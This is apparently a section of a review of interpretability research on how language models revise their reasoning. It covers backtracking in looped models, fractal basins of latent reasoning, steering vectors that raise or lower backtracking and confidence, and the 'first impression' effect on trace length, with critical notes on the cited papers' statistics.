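If a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it revised a deduction, researchers can look for revision in its internal activity. This is easiest in looped models, which pass their internal state through the same layers many times before producing any text. Researchers can convert the state into an answer after each pass and track how the answer changes.

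Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, tested Huginn-0125, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. They gave it 260 four-option multiple-choice questions in 25 different orders and recorded its preferred option over 30 passes. They counted a backtrack if the model preferred one option for at least three passes in a row, then another for at least three, and ended with the second.

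The model backtracked in 32% of cases. When asked how to classify starfish, for example, it first leaned towards "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm", the right answer. In 72% of backtracks, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance level of 25%, but their three figures for wrong options add up to 100%, so chance should be one in three. The 72% rate is still far higher than that.

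Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher when the model backtracked, and conclude that revising improved accuracy. This is only a correlation, and the questions on which the model backtracked may have differed from the others. The new option was right in only 52% of backtracks. If the 34% is a relative difference, accuracy without a backtrack was about 39%. If it is in percentage points, accuracy without a backtrack was 18%, which is worse than guessing.

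Replacing the plausible wrong options with obviously unrelated ones made the model settle sooner. The abstract gives this as a 54% reduction in exploration, but in the main text the harder questions took 54% more passes, which amounts to a 35% reduction. Either way, the experiment shows that the model searches longer when the options are harder to tell apart, but not that backtracking makes the answer more accurate. Testing that would require blocking the backtracks and measuring the effect on accuracy.

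Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, studied small looped models that solve Sudokus, mazes and Countdown problems, among other tasks. They kept the model and the puzzle fixed and changed only the model's starting internal state. On hard puzzles, a tiny change in that state could greatly change how many passes the model needed. They mapped the starting states by solving time and found that the boundaries between fast and slow regions were fractal, with similar detail at smaller and smaller scales.

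The slow runs spent many passes near answers that were almost right. In Sudoku, these were full grids with repeated digits, and in mazes, they were routes into dead ends. These answers are saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. A run that comes close to one can stay near it for a long time before reaching the solution.

Lai and colleagues also followed a small model as it learned to solve systems of eight equations with eight unknowns. Early in training, it settled permanently on wrong solutions. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong solutions changed from stable points to saddle points, and the model suddenly began to solve the systems. This timing fits the idea that the model succeeded because it could now leave a wrong solution, but the researchers didn't test this by changing the stability directly.

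A model that moves from a grid with repeated digits to a correct one has revised something, but it hasn't necessarily identified what caused the conflict. The main measurements also exclude puzzles on which fewer than 90% of the starting states led to the model's final solution, so they describe how models leave wrong solutions more than how often they fail to. A looped model overwrites its state on every pass, while a model that reasons in text can still read its earlier conclusions, so the two may revise differently.

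### Steering a model towards backtracking

In models that write out their reasoning, researchers can test whether internal activity causes backtracking, usually by steering. They record the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token, in two kinds of text and average them for each kind. They subtract one average from the other to get a vector, which they add or subtract while the model is writing.

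Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, built a steering vector from passages that GPT-4o had labelled as backtracking. They tested it on three models distilled from R1, using 50 new tasks. Adding the vector increased the share of text in which the models backtracked, and subtracting it reduced that share. This shows that internal activity controls how much backtracking a model writes. They defined backtracking as switching to another approach and measured how much the models backtracked rather than their accuracy, so the added passages may not have corrected anything.

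*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that vectors taken from activations around the start of the sentence before a backtrack increased backtracking more than vectors taken from the backtracking text itself. This weakens the argument about "aha" in *Position*. If activity in one sentence affects whether the next begins with "wait", the word reflects more than the addition of a single token, but that doesn't mean the model has found a mistake.

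Cheng and colleagues studied what that activity represents. After each answer a model proposed in its trace, they inserted the start of a sentence about its confidence, which the model completed with a rating from 0 to 9. They built a vector from the difference between high and low ratings. The ratings themselves hardly predicted whether the model would stop. Their correlation with stopping was 0.15, compared with a highest possible value of about 0.59 because the model usually carried on.

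Steering the models' confidence had a much larger effect. Steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" by 36 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. Steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22 to 34 points. A vector built from the difference between final and earlier answers changed backtracking about as much but had little effect on the confidence ratings. Low confidence therefore seems to be distinct from backtracking and one of its causes.

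Cheng and colleagues then kept steering the models' confidence from one of the proposed answers to the end of the trace. When steered toward higher confidence, the models proposed about four fewer answers and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, while steering toward lower confidence led to nearly five more answers and about 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy changed little in either case, so most of the reconsideration that steering added or removed can't have affected whether the answer was right.

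### Conflict with an unwritten guess

Low confidence could come from a real conflict in the reasoning or, less usefully, from a conflict between the reasoning and the model's first guess. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that a model forms a quick guess when it reads a question, and keeps reconsidering if its reasoning leads to a different answer. To find the guess, they made models answer immediately, 64 times per question, and compared these guesses with the answer reached after reasoning.

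In three reasoning models, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses were further from the final answer. Harder questions could explain this correlation by producing both bad guesses and long traces. Dang and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much a model wrote before its first answer. That length was about the same whether the guesses were close or far off, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

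Causation was tested in one model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. In the first test, the question was deleted from the prompt as soon as the model reached an answer in its trace. The table shows how much less the model wrote after that point and how its accuracy changed.

| Problem set | Reduction in text after first answer (%) | Accuracy with question kept (%) | Accuracy with question removed (%) |
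|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters, English | 31 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Counting letters, Chinese | 36 | 73.4 | 72.9 |
| KnowLogic (logical reasoning) | 33 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 54 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 34 | 36.7 | 46.7 |

The model wrote much less and did about as well. The larger gains on AIME amount to one and three problems out of 30. But deleting the question removes the information the model would need for a proper check, as well as the source of the first guess. In a constraint puzzle, that information would include any clues the model hadn't copied into its trace, so a model that had misread a clue would have no way to discover the mistake.

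The second intervention changed the guess more directly. For each letter-counting question, Dang and colleagues trained the model on 50 statements of an answer, then asked it that question. They compared the results with those from training on statements about other words. On questions where the model's guesses had been furthest off, training on the correct answer made the traces 31% shorter. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 76.6%, as expected, since the training had included the answer.

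Stating a wrong answer made the traces 28% longer on questions where the guesses had been closest. The model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.4%, even though it could still count the letters in its trace and there was more reason to doubt the guess.
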